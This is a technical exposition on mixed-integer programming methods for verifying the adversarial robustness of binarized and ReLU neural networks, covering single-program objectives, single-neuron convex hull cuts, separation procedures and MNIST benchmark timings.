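For one fixed wrong class t, the score difference is a linear function of the outputs x_i of the last hidden layer:

f_t − f_t̄ = Σ_i 2g_ti x_i + h_t,

where g_ti = W_ti − W_t̄i is the difference between the neuron's weights to the two classes, and h_t = b_t − b_t̄ − Σ_i g_ti is a constant.

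Verification has to maximise the largest of several such functions, which is not linear. A new variable w can represent the largest, but w must then be no larger than at least one of the functions, and linear constraints can't express "at least one" without extra binary variables. Minimising the largest would be easier, because it would be enough to require w to be at least as large as each function and minimise w.

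The older approach avoids the difficulty by solving a separate program for each wrong class, nine in all for the ten digits of MNIST. The image is ε-verified if all nine maxima are zero or less. Han and Gómez used this approach in *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks*, as did Lubczyk and Neto in *Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming* (2024). The experiments in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* targeted only the runner-up class, which is reasonable when looking for an attack, but proving that this class can't win doesn't rule out the other eight.

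The nine programs model the same network and allowed inputs with different objectives, so the solver may repeat a lot of work. For ordinary networks with ReLU neurons, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, had already put all wrong classes into one program. They use one variable for the highest wrong score and one binary variable per class to indicate which class attains it. Big-M constraints link the score variable to the binary ones. Before solving, they drop every class whose score can never exceed that of some other wrong class.

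### Letting the program choose the class

Kim and Luedtke's single program also has a binary variable z_t for each wrong class, where z_t = 1 means that the program compares class t with the correct one. Multiplying each score difference by its z_t and adding them up gives the objective

Σ_t z_t (Σ_i 2g_ti x_i + h_t).

This contains products z_t x_i of two variables, so it isn't linear yet. Kim and Luedtke replace each product with a new binary variable v_ti:

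maximise Σ_t Σ_i 2g_ti v_ti + Σ_t h_t z_t

subject to

Σ_t z_t = 1,

Σ_t v_ti = x_i for every neuron i in the last hidden layer,

v_ti ≤ z_t for every wrong class t and every such neuron i,

together with the constraints for the neurons and the inputs. All sums over t leave out the correct class.

These constraints force v_ti to equal z_t x_i. By the first constraint, exactly one class s has z_s = 1, and every other class t has z_t = 0. For each of those other classes, v_ti lies between 0 and z_t = 0, so v_ti = 0 = z_t x_i. The sum Σ_t v_ti = x_i then reduces to v_si = x_i, which equals z_s x_i because z_s = 1. This argument relies on v_ti ≥ 0 but not on v_ti being an integer, so one could declare these variables continuous.

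Without the constraint v_ti ≤ z_t, the solver could set z_t = 1 for a class with a large constant h_t and assign the outputs x_i to a different class with more favourable weights. The resulting objective value would belong to neither class.

The equation Σ_t v_ti = x_i is what results from multiplying Σ_t z_t = 1 by x_i. Mallach (2016), in *Compact Linearization for Binary Quadratic Problems subject to Assignment Constraints*, analyses this technique in general and compares it with the standard way to linearise a product, which uses three inequalities:

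v_ti ≤ z_t, v_ti ≤ x_i and v_ti ≥ z_t + x_i − 1.

Kim and Luedtke's constraints imply all three, even for fractional values. The second holds because v_ti is one of several nonnegative terms that add up to x_i. The third holds because the other terms add up to at most 1 − z_t, so v_ti is at least x_i − (1 − z_t).

Kim and Luedtke's constraints also exclude fractional points that the standard inequalities allow. For example, suppose there are two wrong classes, each with z_t = ½, and x_i = ½. The standard inequalities let each v_ti take any value from 0 to ½ independently, whereas the equation makes the two add up to ½. With nine wrong classes and 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, there are 900 products, for which the standard method needs 2,700 inequalities and Kim and Luedtke's needs 1,000 constraints.

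### A weaker bound, but a single search

Combining the wrong classes in one program can weaken the LP bound. Suppose there are two wrong classes, A and B, and the last hidden layer has two neurons with outputs x₁ and x₂. The neurons' weights are −1 and −1 to the correct class, +1 and −1 to A, and −1 and +1 to B, and all biases are 0. The score differences are then 4x₁ − 2 for A and 4x₂ − 2 for B. If each neuron takes a majority vote over three values fixed at 1, 0 and 0, both output 0, so both differences are −2 and the input is verified. But the big-M constraints in the LP allow each output to be as high as ½.

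The LP bound for each separate program is 4 · ½ − 2 = 0, so both finish at the first node. In the single program, the LP relaxation allows half of each class, with z_A = z_B = ½ and x₁ = x₂ = ½. The first neuron's output can then go entirely to A and the second's entirely to B, so that v_A1 = v_B2 = ½ and the other two products are 0. This gives an objective of 4 · ½ + 4 · ½ − 2 = 2, which is too high for the solver to stop at the first node. It has to branch on z_A, and the two branches are the two separate programs.

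In general, any LP solution for a single class t is also feasible for the combined program with z_t = 1, so the combined bound is never lower than the highest of the separate bounds. The combined program may still shorten the search. When the solver branches on a hidden neuron and leaves the z_t open, each branch it discards is ruled out for all nine classes at once. An attack on any class also ends the whole search. Whether this outweighs the weaker bound has to be tested by experiment.

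### Nine networks and a search for hard cases

Kim and Luedtke trained nine networks on MNIST, with 784 input pixels in steps of 1/255:

| Network | Neurons in each hidden layer | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100 | 7.53% |
| 2 | 200, 100 | 5.52% |
| 3 | 300, 200 | 4.19% |
| 4 | 100, 100, 100 | 7.33% |
| 5 | 200, 100, 100 | 5.08% |
| 6 | 300, 200, 100 | 3.68% |
| 7 | 200, 100, 100, 100 | 5.04% |
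| 8 | 300, 200, 100, 100 | 3.46% |
| 9 | 500, 300, 200, 100 | 2.32% |

These networks are small, and even the best makes more errors than the networks of Courbariaux and colleagues. For each network, Kim and Luedtke picked ten test images at random, one for each digit.

An arbitrary ε would often make the question trivial, so ε is set by a search. Under the ℓ₁ norm, the search starts at ε = 1 and doubles ε as long as the method verifies the image. After the first failure, it tries the midpoint between the largest ε that succeeded and the smallest that failed. It stops after six attempts, so each network provides 60 instances per method. If the method can verify an image up to ε = 5.5, the attempts are 1, 2, 4, 8, 6 and 5, and the recorded result is 5. A time-out counts as a failure, so the result measures how much a method can prove in the time available, and the network may be more robust.

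Kim and Luedtke ran Gurobi 10.0.3 on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-10700 processor and 32 GB of memory. Each instance had a limit of one hour. Methods that add inequalities could use at most 2,700 seconds of that hour to generate them. For the per-class programs, the hour was divided into nine limits of 400 seconds.

### Nine searches against one

The table compares the two objectives under the ℓ₁ norm, without added cuts. Time-outs are in brackets. For the per-class programs, an instance counts as a time-out if any of the nine reached its time limit.

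| Network | Shared instances | Per-class programs (s) | Single program (s) | Mean largest ε verified, per-class | Mean largest ε verified, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 153.1 (3) | 29.4 (0) | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 2 | 57 | 721.9 (12) | 110.5 (0) | 6.15 | 6.48 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,420.8 (10) | 358.9 (0) | 1.60 | 5.45 |
| 4 | 59 | 269.7 (8) | 58.4 (2) | 6.07 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 56 | 986.5 (18) | 286.5 (8) | 5.55 | 6.35 |
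| 6 | 39 | 1,941.8 (18) | 568.3 (7) | 2.95 | 4.30 |
| 7 | 56 | 972.3 (22) | 279.7 (12) | 4.51 | 5.06 |
| 8 | 34 | 1,654.4 (17) | 503.1 (7) | 2.51 | 3.89 |
| 9 | 18 | 2,852.2 (13) | 710.8 (3) | 0.64 | 2.17 |

The times are shifted geometric means, calculated by adding one second to each run's time, taking the geometric mean and subtracting one second from the result. This keeps a few very slow runs from dominating the average. For times of 1, 10 and 3,600 seconds, the ordinary mean is about 1,204 seconds and the shifted geometric mean is about 42.

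The single program was faster on every network, by a factor of 3.3 to 6.5. It ran out of time on 39 of the 399 shared instances, compared with 121 for the per-class programs. It also verified larger changes on every network except the smallest, where the two methods tied. An ℓ₁ distance of 7.23 can turn seven pixels from black to white.

All of these factors are below nine, so each per-class program took less time on average than the single program. On network 1, the average was about 17 seconds, against 29.4 for the single program. This fits the single program's weaker LP bound. Its search is harder than a typical search for one class, but much easier than all nine together.

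The set-up puts the per-class programs at some disadvantage. It doesn't allow time left over from eight easy classes to go to a difficult one. The times also cover all nine programs, although a user could stop as soon as one finds an adversarial input.

The choice of instances probably has the opposite effect. The averages include only values of ε that both searches tried. Once one method verifies an image at some ε and the other fails, the first search moves to larger values and the second to smaller ones, so they have no later values in common for that image. The comparison therefore leaves out the larger values of ε that only the single program reached. Some networks also have few shared instances. Both searches start at ε = 1 for all ten images, so ten of the 18 shared instances on network 9 are at the starting value.

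Kim and Luedtke repeated the comparison with the other two norms on network 5 only, starting from 1/255 for ℓ∞ and 1/32 for ℓ₂. The advantage was smaller in these runs. For ℓ∞, the mean time fell from 143.1 to 78.1 seconds over 47 shared instances, and time-outs fell from 16 to 6. For ℓ₂, the mean time fell from 502.9 to 311.6 seconds over 17 instances, and time-outs fell from 12 to 2.

Both methods did poorly under ℓ₂. The single program verified changes up to 0.051 on average, and the per-class programs only up to 0.029, which is less than the starting value. The ℓ₁ results for the same network imply a larger ℓ₂ bound. With 784 pixels, the ℓ₁ size of a change is at most √784 = 28 times its ℓ₂ size, so an image verified up to an ℓ₁ distance of 6.35 is also verified up to an ℓ₂ distance of 6.35/28, or about 0.23. Unless the ten images differed greatly between the two experiments, the linear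 ℓ₁ program would have given an ℓ₂ bound more than four times as large as the quadratic program did. Much of the difficulty under ℓ₂ therefore seems to come from the quadratic constraint and how the solver handles it.

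## The convex hull of a single neuron

The per-class programs and the single program use the same big-M constraints for the hidden layers, so they have the same slack there. Some of this slack can be removed by tightening the constraints on each neuron separately. In *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks* (May 2021), Shaoning Han and Andrés Gómez derived the tightest linear description of a neuron with zero bias and no zero weights. Han still lists the paper as a technical report in *Publications*. Kim and Luedtke extended the result to neurons with any integer bias and with zero weights. Trained networks need the bias because folding batch normalisation into a threshold usually produces a nonzero one.

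### Three inputs again

The convex hull of a neuron encloses a finite set of points, each consisting of an input pattern and its output. The majority neuron with three inputs has eight such points in four dimensions, from (0, 0, 0) with output 0 to (1, 1, 1) with output 1. At the input (0, 0, 1), the neuron's big-M constraints allow the output u to be ½, although its true value is 0.

A majority of three must include at least one of any two inputs. If u = 1, then x₁ or x₂ is 1, so all eight points satisfy

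x₁ + x₂ ≥ u.

At (0, 0, 1) the left side is 0, so this cut forces u to 0. Setting x₁ = x₂ = 1 is enough for an output of 1, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + u also holds. The other two pairs of inputs give four more inequalities of the same kind. With the big-M constraints and the bounds 0 and 1 on each variable, there are 16 inequalities, which together describe the hull exactly.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Range of u with big-M constraints | Range of u in the convex hull |
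|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 to ½ | 0 |
| (1, ½, 0) | ¼ to ¾ | ½ |
| (1, ¼, ¼) | ¼ to ¾ | ¼ to ½ |
| (½, ½, ½) | ¼ to ¾ | ¼ to ¾ |
| (1, 1, 0) | ½ to 1 | 1 |

The big-M ranges depend only on the sum of the inputs, which is 1½ in all three middle rows. The hull also depends on how that sum is distributed among the inputs. For (1, ½, 0), the hull allows only the output ½, because the only weighted average of 0/1 patterns that gives this input is an equal mix of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), whose outputs are 0 and 1.

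Volume gives a rough overall comparison. The unrounded big-M constraints leave 0.73 of the four-dimensional unit cube, the rounded ones leave 0.46, and the hull fills 0.33.

When every input is 0 or 1, the single-neuron hull allows only the true output, as in the first and last rows. This holds for every neuron because a pattern of zeros and ones is not an average of other such patterns.

### Two inequalities for every subset

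For a general neuron with weights W_j, let J be any subset of the inputs with nonzero weight. Kim and Luedtke's Theorem 3 says that the hull consists of the points with all coordinates between 0 and 1 that satisfy, for every J,

Σ_{j∈J} [W_j (2x_j − 1) − (2u − 1)] ≥ (R − UB + 1) u,

Σ_{j∈J} [W_j (2x_j − 1) − (2u − 1)] ≤ (R − LB − 1)(1 − u).

The constants R, LB and UB are the ones in the big-M constraints.

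A change of variables makes these much easier to read. Let p_j = x_j if W_j = +1 and p_j = 1 − x_j if W_j = −1, so that p_j = 1 means input j pushes the neuron towards an output of 1. Let n be the number of nonzero weights. The neuron then outputs 1 when at least k of the p_j are 1, where k = ⌈(n − b)/2⌉. (With zero bias this is a majority vote in which ties count as 1.) If |J| is the number of inputs in J, the two families become

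Σ_{j∈J} p_j ≥ (k − (n − |J|)) u,

Σ_{j∈J} p_j ≤ |J| u + (k − 1)(1 − u).

Every binary input pattern satisfies both inequalities. If the output is 1, at least k of the p_j are 1, and at most n − |J| of those can lie outside J, so at least k − (n − |J|) lie inside. If the output is 0, at most k − 1 of the p_j are 1, so at most k − 1 of those in J are 1. The lower bound on the sum over J is 0 when the output is 0, and the upper bound is |J| when the output is 1, so these bounds always hold.

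The big-M constraints are the case where J contains every input. The inequalities then become Σ_j p_j ≥ k u and Σ_j p_j ≤ n u + (k − 1)(1 − u). The sum S = 2 Σ_j W_j x_j equals 2 Σ_j p_j + LB, while k = (R + 1 − LB)/2 and n = (UB − LB)/2. Substituting these into the two inequalities gives the pair from the standard encoding.

The bounds on the variables already imply the first family's inequalities when |J| ≤ n − k and the second family's when |J| ≤ k − 1. Unless the neuron is constant, this leaves exactly 2ⁿ inequalities across the two families, or about 10³⁰ for a neuron with 100 inputs. For any k strictly between 1 and n, each of these defines a facet of the hull, so none is redundant. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, credit Han and Gómez with showing that a binary activation can need exponentially many inequalities.

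At the extremes of k, only a few of these inequalities are needed. A neuron with k = n computes "and", like some of the neurons in Goyal and Dutta's hardness proof. The first family then reduces to u ≤ p_j for each input j, since adding these up gives all the others, and the second family reduces to u ≥ Σ_j p_j − (n − 1). With two inputs, these are the three standard inequalities for a product of binary variables, which Kim and Luedtke improved on in their objective. For an "and" with many inputs, the big-M constraints are much weaker than the hull. If one of 100 inputs is 0 and the others are 1, they allow u = 0.99, whereas the hull forces u = 0.

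### Why no further inequalities are needed

The counting argument shows that the inequalities are valid. The harder part is proving that they are sufficient, meaning that every point satisfying all of them is an average of actual input-output pairs. Kim and Luedtke prove this by building the hull from two simpler ones. Their proof is shorter when written in terms of the p_j.

We first split the points by output. The points with u = 1 are the 0/1 patterns with Σ_j p_j ≥ k, and those with u = 0 are the patterns with Σ_j p_j ≤ k − 1.

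The hull of each half is the set of points that satisfy the same inequality, with each p_j allowed to take any value from 0 to 1. This is because the constraint matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. Each corner of the region solves a square system of equations, so Cramer's rule gives its coordinates as ratios of determinants. These ratios are whole numbers because the denominator is ±1 and the constants in the equations are whole numbers.

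A direct argument also shows that every corner of the region has whole-number coordinates. At a corner of an n-dimensional region, n independent constraints hold with equality. Only one of them can be the constraint on the sum, so at least n − 1 of the p_j are 0 or 1. If one remains, it must be a whole number too, because the sum equals the rounded threshold. Without rounding, the majority neuron would output 1 when the sum is at least 1½, and the region would have a corner at (1, ½, 0).

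The third step joins the halves. A point (p, u) lies in the hull of their union if it is a weighted average of a point p′ from the first half's hull and a point p″ from the second's. The output is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the weight on p′ must be u:

p = u p′ + (1 − u) p″.

This equation multiplies unknowns, which a linear program can't do. Balas's work on disjunctive programming (1985) gets around the problem by treating the scaled point r = u p′ as the unknown. Multiplying the constraints on p′ by u, and those on p″ by 1 − u, gives the linear system

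0 ≤ r_j ≤ u and 0 ≤ p_j − r_j ≤ 1 − u for every j,

Σ_j r_j ≥ k u,

Σ_j (p_j − r_j) ≤ (k − 1)(1 − u).

The point (p, u) is in the hull exactly when some r satisfies this system. In general, Balas's construction gives the closure of the hull, but both halves here are finite sets, so the hull is already closed.

This system could be given to a solver as it stands. It is exact, and its size grows only linearly with the number of inputs, but it adds a variable r_j for every connection between hidden neurons. In Kim and Luedtke's largest network, with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, that would mean up to 230,000 new variables, with four inequalities for each.

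The last step removes the r_j by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which eliminates a variable from a system of linear inequalities by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. Here there is a shortcut. Both constraints on the sums become easier to satisfy as the r_j grow, so each r_j can sit at its largest allowed value, which is the smaller of p_j and u. What remains is

Σ_j min(p_j, u) ≥ k u,

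Σ_j max(p_j − u, 0) ≤ (k − 1)(1 − u).

These two conditions describe the whole hull, but they aren't linear. The sum of minima is at least k u exactly when every sum formed by choosing one of the two terms for each j is at least k u. Choosing p_j for the inputs in J and u for the others gives Σ_{j∈J} p_j + (n − |J|) u ≥ k u, which is the first family. The second condition gives the second family in the same way, with p_j − u for the inputs in J and 0 for the others.

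Theorem 3 covers only the hidden layers after the first, where the inputs are 0 or 1, and Kim and Luedtke say that the inequalities cannot be used in the first layer when q = 255. As printed, with the constants for binary inputs, they can't. But the proof also works for grey pixels if R + 1 and R − 1 become R + 1/q and R − 1/q. A corner still has at most one pixel strictly between 0 and 1, and the sum forces that pixel to a multiple of 1/q. For the majority neuron with three grey pixels and q = 255, the cut for the first two pixels is

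x₁ + x₂ ≥ (128/255) u.

This cut is valid because an output of 1 requires a sum of at least 383/255, and x₃ contributes at most 1. At (0, 0, 1), the cut forces u to 0, whereas the big-M constraints allow u = 255/383, or about 0.67. Kim and Luedtke add no cuts of this kind in their experiments with grey images, so the first layer stays as loose as before.

### Finding the most violated inequality

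Separation over all these inequalities turns out to be very cheap. Suppose the LP returns a point (x, u). In Kim and Luedtke's form, the right side of the first family doesn't depend on J, so the most violated inequality is the one with the smallest left side. That side is a sum with one term per input, and an input belongs in J exactly when its term is negative:

W_j (2x_j − 1) < 2u − 1, or equivalently p_j < u.

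For the second family, J instead contains the inputs with p_j > u. One pass over the inputs finds both subsets. If the point satisfies the two resulting inequalities, it satisfies all the others.

For the majority neuron at (0, 0, 1) with u = ½, the right side of the comparison is 0 and the left sides are −1, −1 and 1, so J = {1, 2}. The first family's inequality becomes −2 ≥ −1, which is false. This inequality simplifies to the cut x₁ + x₂ ≥ u. In the second family, J = {3} and the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 1, which holds.

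Han and Gómez also give closed forms for the two envelopes of the neuron, the largest and the smallest output that the hull allows at a given input. In terms of the p_j, the largest output is the smallest of 1 and the ratios

(sum of the m smallest p_j) / (m − n + k), for m from n − k + 1 to n.

For the majority neuron, m = 2 gives the sum of the two smallest inputs and m = 3 gives half the total. A similar formula with the m largest p_j gives the smallest output. Computing either envelope takes little more than sorting the inputs.

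Kim and Luedtke use the separation rule in the following loop:

1. Solve the LP relaxation of the single program, with all cuts found so far.
2. For each neuron in the second and later hidden layers, form the two subsets J and check the two inequalities.
3. Add the violated ones to the program, which means at most two per neuron.
4. Return to step 1, unless there was no violated inequality or the LP bound has failed to improve by 1% over the last ten rounds.

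Gurobi then runs branch and bound on the program with the cuts included. Checking the inequalities takes almost no time even for the largest network, where each round compares at most 230,000 inputs twice. Solving the LP takes much longer, and the cuts added in one round make it larger for the next. The largest network has 600 neurons after the first hidden layer, so one round can add 1,200 cuts to a program that started with 2,200 big-M constraints.

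### When the inputs are one half

At the input (½, ½, ½), the hull in the table allows the same range of u as the big-M constraints. The same holds at the all-½ input for every neuron, whatever its bias and number of inputs, and the separation rule gives a short proof.

If every x_j is ½, every p_j is ½ too. In the first family, J contains the inputs with p_j < u. For u > ½, J contains all inputs, and the resulting inequality is a big-M constraint. For u ≤ ½, J is empty, and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ (k − n) u, which holds for any neuron that can output 1. In the second family, J contains all inputs for u < ½, which gives the other big-M constraint, and is empty for u ≥ ½. So the strongest inequality available at this point is always one the program already contains.

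For a single neuron, the same thing happens whenever all the p_j are equal, at ½ or any other value, and more generally whenever every p_j lies within the range of u that the big-M constraints allow. The value ½ matters because it affects a whole layer at once, since an input of ½ gives p_j = ½ for every neuron, whatever the sign of its weight. Other inputs give different values for different neurons. For example, an input of 0.3 gives p_j = 0.3 for a neuron with weight +1 and 0.7 for a neuron with weight −1.

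This limits what the cuts can do in a deep network. In the earlier example with 100 neurons per layer, the LP solution had every output at ½ until the last hidden layer and reached a score difference of about 98 out of a possible 100. That solution satisfies all single-neuron inequalities in the later layers, so adding them all would leave the bound at 98 or more. The cuts don't improve the bound in the small example with two layers of majority neurons either, because each neuron in it receives three equal inputs.

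The cuts can lose their effect even when the LP solution is not exactly at ½. By contrast, a cut can help a lot when a neuron has 100 inputs, all weights +1 and zero bias, so that k = 50. If 49 inputs are 1 and 51 are 0, the neuron is one input short and outputs 0. The big-M constraint 49 ≥ 50u allows u = 0.98, while the cut for the 51 zero inputs requires their sum to be at least u. This forces u = 0, which is about as large an improvement as a single cut can make.

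If each of the 51 zero inputs rises to 1/51, or about 0.02, their sum is 1 and the cut allows u = 1. No other valid inequality could prevent this, because these inputs with an output of 1 are the average of 51 valid points. Each point has the same 49 ones plus a single one among the other inputs, and the neuron outputs 1 for all of them. So in a layer of this width, a neuron close to its threshold loses the entire benefit of the cut when its inputs move about 0.02 away from whole numbers. A neuron that is ten inputs short, with 40 ones and 60 zeros, loses it when each of the 60 zeros rises to 1/6.

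The cuts are strongest when branching has fixed all of a neuron's inputs, but the solver hardly needs them then. The big-M constraint already gives u ≤ 0.98, and since u must be an integer, the solver can round this bound down to 0 without them. The cuts are useful mainly when the inputs are close to 0 or 1 in the LP solution but branching has not yet fixed them.

### The 2021 experiments

The networks in the 2021 experiments were well suited to the new inequalities. According to Kim and Luedtke, Han and Gómez used six small networks trained on MNIST, three with a single hidden layer of 32, 64 or 128 neurons and three with two hidden layers of those widths. Grey values below 128 in the images were set to 0 and the rest to 1, so the first hidden layer had binary inputs and the inequalities applied there too.

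In these tests, the single-neuron inequalities lowered the LP bound. The improvement was smaller for networks with two hidden layers than for those with one, and it shrank as ε grew.

Both trends follow from the inequalities. Consider a first-layer neuron that outputs 0 for the original image, and suppose that d more of its pixels would have to flip in the right direction to change its output to 1. Let J contain the pixels with p_j = 0 in the original image. There are n − k + d of them, so the inequality for J is Σ_{j∈J} p_j ≥ d u. Under the ℓ₁ norm, a perturbation of size ε can raise the left side to at most ε, and therefore

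u ≤ ε/d.

The big-M constraint gives only u ≤ 1 − (d − ε)/k. For a neuron with 784 input pixels, zero bias and d = 20, this limits u to 0.95 when one pixel may flip and to 0.96 when five may flip, while the hull limits it to 0.05 and 0.25. The cuts therefore keep the first layer's outputs close to their true values when ε is small, but less so as ε approaches d.

The second hidden layer receives these slightly fractional outputs, and small deviations across many inputs add up. Suppose a neuron there has 128 inputs and zero bias and is three inputs short of its threshold, so that 67 of its p_j should be 0. If each of these can rise to 0.05, their sum can reach 3.35, and the inequality for that subset, Σ_{j∈J} p_j ≥ 3u, no longer prevents u = 1. Cuts that worked well in the first layer then have little effect in the second.

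When Kim and Luedtke tested the inequalities again on the same six networks, the bounds fell as they had in 2021, but verification took longer.

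## Cuts for neurons with more output levels, and the ReLU precedent

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) derived hull inequalities for ReLU neurons in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, three years before Han and Gómez did so for binarised neurons. The ReLU cuts made a solver seven times as fast. The two sets of inequalities work in almost the same way, but BNNs may not see a similar gain, because a binarised neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing gradually with its inputs as a ReLU neuron's does. Tests on neurons with 4 to 32 output levels, which lie between the two, suggest that the size of the jump matters.

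### The hull of a ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron outputs y = max(0, a), where a = Σ_j w_j x_j + b and each input lies between known bounds. In the integer program, a binary variable z is 1 if the neuron is active (y = a) and 0 if it is inactive (y = 0). If a ranges from L to U, the big-M constraints are

y ≥ a, y ≥ 0, y ≤ a − L(1 − z) and y ≤ Uz.

Anderson and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. For the input (1, 0), a is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the LP relaxation allows y = ¼ with z = ½. The error can be much larger in a neuron with many inputs. Suppose a is the sum of 100 inputs between −1 and 1. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the true output is 0, but the LP relaxation allows 50.

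As with the binary neuron, the hull has one inequality for every subset J of the inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1 and positive weights, it is

y ≤ Σ_{j∈J} w_j x_j + (b + Σ_{j∉J} w_j) z.

If J contains all inputs or none, this is one of the two big-M upper bounds. In the example, J = {2} gives y ≤ x₂ − ½z. At the input (1, 0) this forces both y and z to 0, because y can't be negative.

A neuron with n nonzero weights has 2ⁿ of these inequalities and none is redundant, but one pass over the inputs finds the most violated one. Its set J contains exactly the inputs with x_j < z, the same comparison as p_j < u for a binary neuron.

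### The sevenfold speed-up

Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on a small MNIST network with 692 ReLU neurons. For each of 100 images, they picked one wrong class at random and maximised the difference between its score and the correct class's score over inputs within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from the image, with a limit of 30 minutes. They trained the network twice, the second time with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The times are shifted geometric means.

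| Method | Standard training (s) | L1 regularisation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with hull cuts, Gurobi's own cuts off | 174.5 | 9.2 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233.5 | 434.7 |
| Extended formulation | 890.2 | 1,120.1 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800.0 | 1,646.5 |

The extended formulation is the ReLU counterpart of the exact system in the binary neuron's proof, with its extra variable r_j for every connection.

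The factor of seven compares the first two rows for standard training. It probably understates the difference, because 79 of the 100 runs with Gurobi's own cuts reached the time limit and were counted as 1,800 seconds. The factor rises to 47 on the regularised network, although that problem is easier. Simple bounds are enough to prove that 73% of its ReLU neurons are always active or always inactive, compared with 28% after standard training, which leaves about 190 binary variables instead of 500.

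In a shorter version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues also tried a larger network with ε = 10/256, and compared only the bounds at the first node. Without cuts, the bound averaged 302 and took 3 seconds to compute. The hull cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cuts lowered it to 247 but took 613 seconds, and Gurobi couldn't solve even the first LP of the extended formulation within 30 minutes. The hull cuts therefore tighten the bound efficiently, but 255 is still far above the bound of zero or less that verification requires.

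### Separation inside the search tree

Kim and Luedtke's loop adds all its cuts before branching begins. Anderson and colleagues instead used a callback, a function that the solver calls at certain points while it runs. The function receives the current LP solution, runs the separation rule and returns any inequality that the solution violates. This can produce cuts that would have had no effect at the first node, because branching changes the LP solution and the new solution can violate other inequalities.

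In a ReLU network, branching also narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons' outputs, which can give tighter inequalities that are valid only in that branch. Branching doesn't tighten the inequalities for the hidden layers of a BNN, because fixing a 0/1 input restricts a neuron's hull to one of its faces, which the original inequalities already describe exactly.

Cuts also make the LP harder to solve at later nodes. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues warn in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) that this can make the full hull perform worse than the big-M constraints.

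In slides with the same title, Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021) cite De Palma and colleagues for the claim that Anderson's method scales poorly to large networks. They also cite a finding by Botoeva and colleagues that callback frequencies below 0.025% give the best balance. At that rate, the solver separates cuts less than once in 4,000 opportunities, and nearly all the work in the tree is ordinary branching.

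Tsay and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no callback. They divide the inputs of each neuron into groups and write down the hull as if each group were a single input. One group gives the big-M relaxation, and one group per input gives the full hull. In their tests, a few groups worked much better than one, but adding more eventually made performance worse. On MNIST verification with ε = 0.05, Gurobi solved 82 instances within an hour with one group, 92 with two and 90 with four. On a harder CIFAR-10 test, it solved 40, 72 and 35. In another CIFAR-10 experiment with up to ten groups, one group did worst, but performance declined again from seven groups on.

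This trade-off is less severe for a verifier that only calculates a bound and never branches. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues eliminate z and use the resulting hull only to calculate bounds. Their method can fail to verify a robust image, but it verified many more images than comparable methods with a modest increase in computation. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) adds explicit bounds on each neuron's weighted sum to the same relaxation and replaces the general LP solver with specialised algorithms.

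### Single-neuron envelopes in global optimisation

In 2025, Witte, Lüthje and colleagues asked in *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks* whether the tightest description of a single neuron is worth the computation it requires in an exact search. Their neurons use the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, and their solver, MAiNGO, branches on continuous variables. They compared each neuron's envelope, the tightest convex lower bound and concave upper bound on its output, with bounds that take less computation and treat the weighted sum and the hyperbolic tangent separately.

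They first trained networks to imitate a function of two variables with several local minima, and minimised the networks' output. With one hidden layer, the envelopes gave tighter bounds near the corners of the input range but no improvement at its centre. The same is true of binarised neurons, whose hull is exact at 0/1 inputs and adds nothing when every input is ½. With three hidden layers, the envelopes had almost no advantage on the full input range, but the advantage reappeared on the smaller ranges deeper in the tree.

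In the deeper networks the envelopes slightly reduced the number of iterations, but the total time was longer for every network size. One reason is that an envelope can require as many one-dimensional calculations as the neuron has inputs.

Results on three engineering problems were no more encouraging. For a fermentation process, the two methods performed about equally. For a compressor plant, the envelopes took about 39% more time and 26% more iterations. For a Carnot battery, which stores electricity as heat, they used 2.55% fewer iterations but took 2.48% more time.

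Another technique, tightening the range of each neuron's weighted sum, reduced the time by up to a factor of 100 in the deepest network. It worked better with the less compute-intensive bounds than with the envelopes, because those bounds can use the narrower range directly.

Separation for BNNs takes a single pass over the inputs, so the time needed to calculate envelopes is not a reason to avoid cuts for these networks. The loss of tightness in deeper layers is a more relevant concern, because it doesn't depend on how fast the calculation is.

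### Staircase activations

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette extended the hull to what they call staircase functions. A staircase function has any number of pieces and may jump between them. Each piece is either flat or has the same slope as the other sloping pieces. The ReLU function has one flat and one sloping piece, and the sign function has two flat ones. Activations that store their output in a few bits have more flat pieces, for example four when the output has two bits.

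Their formulation uses a binary variable z_i for each piece i. Exactly one of these variables is 1, indicating the piece on which the weighted sum falls. The Cayley embedding is the convex hull of all valid combinations of inputs, output and indicators, so it is the tightest convex description of one neuron in these variables.

For example, let a neuron add three inputs between 0 and 1, round the sum to the nearest whole number and divide by 3. It has the levels 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and its thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Its output is (z₂ + 2z₃ + 3z₄)/3, and the big-M constraints are

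0.5z₂ + 1.5z₃ + 2.5z₄ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1.5z₂ + 2.5z₃ + 3z₄.

For the input (1, 0, 0) the true output is ⅓, but these constraints allow anything from ⅙ to ½.

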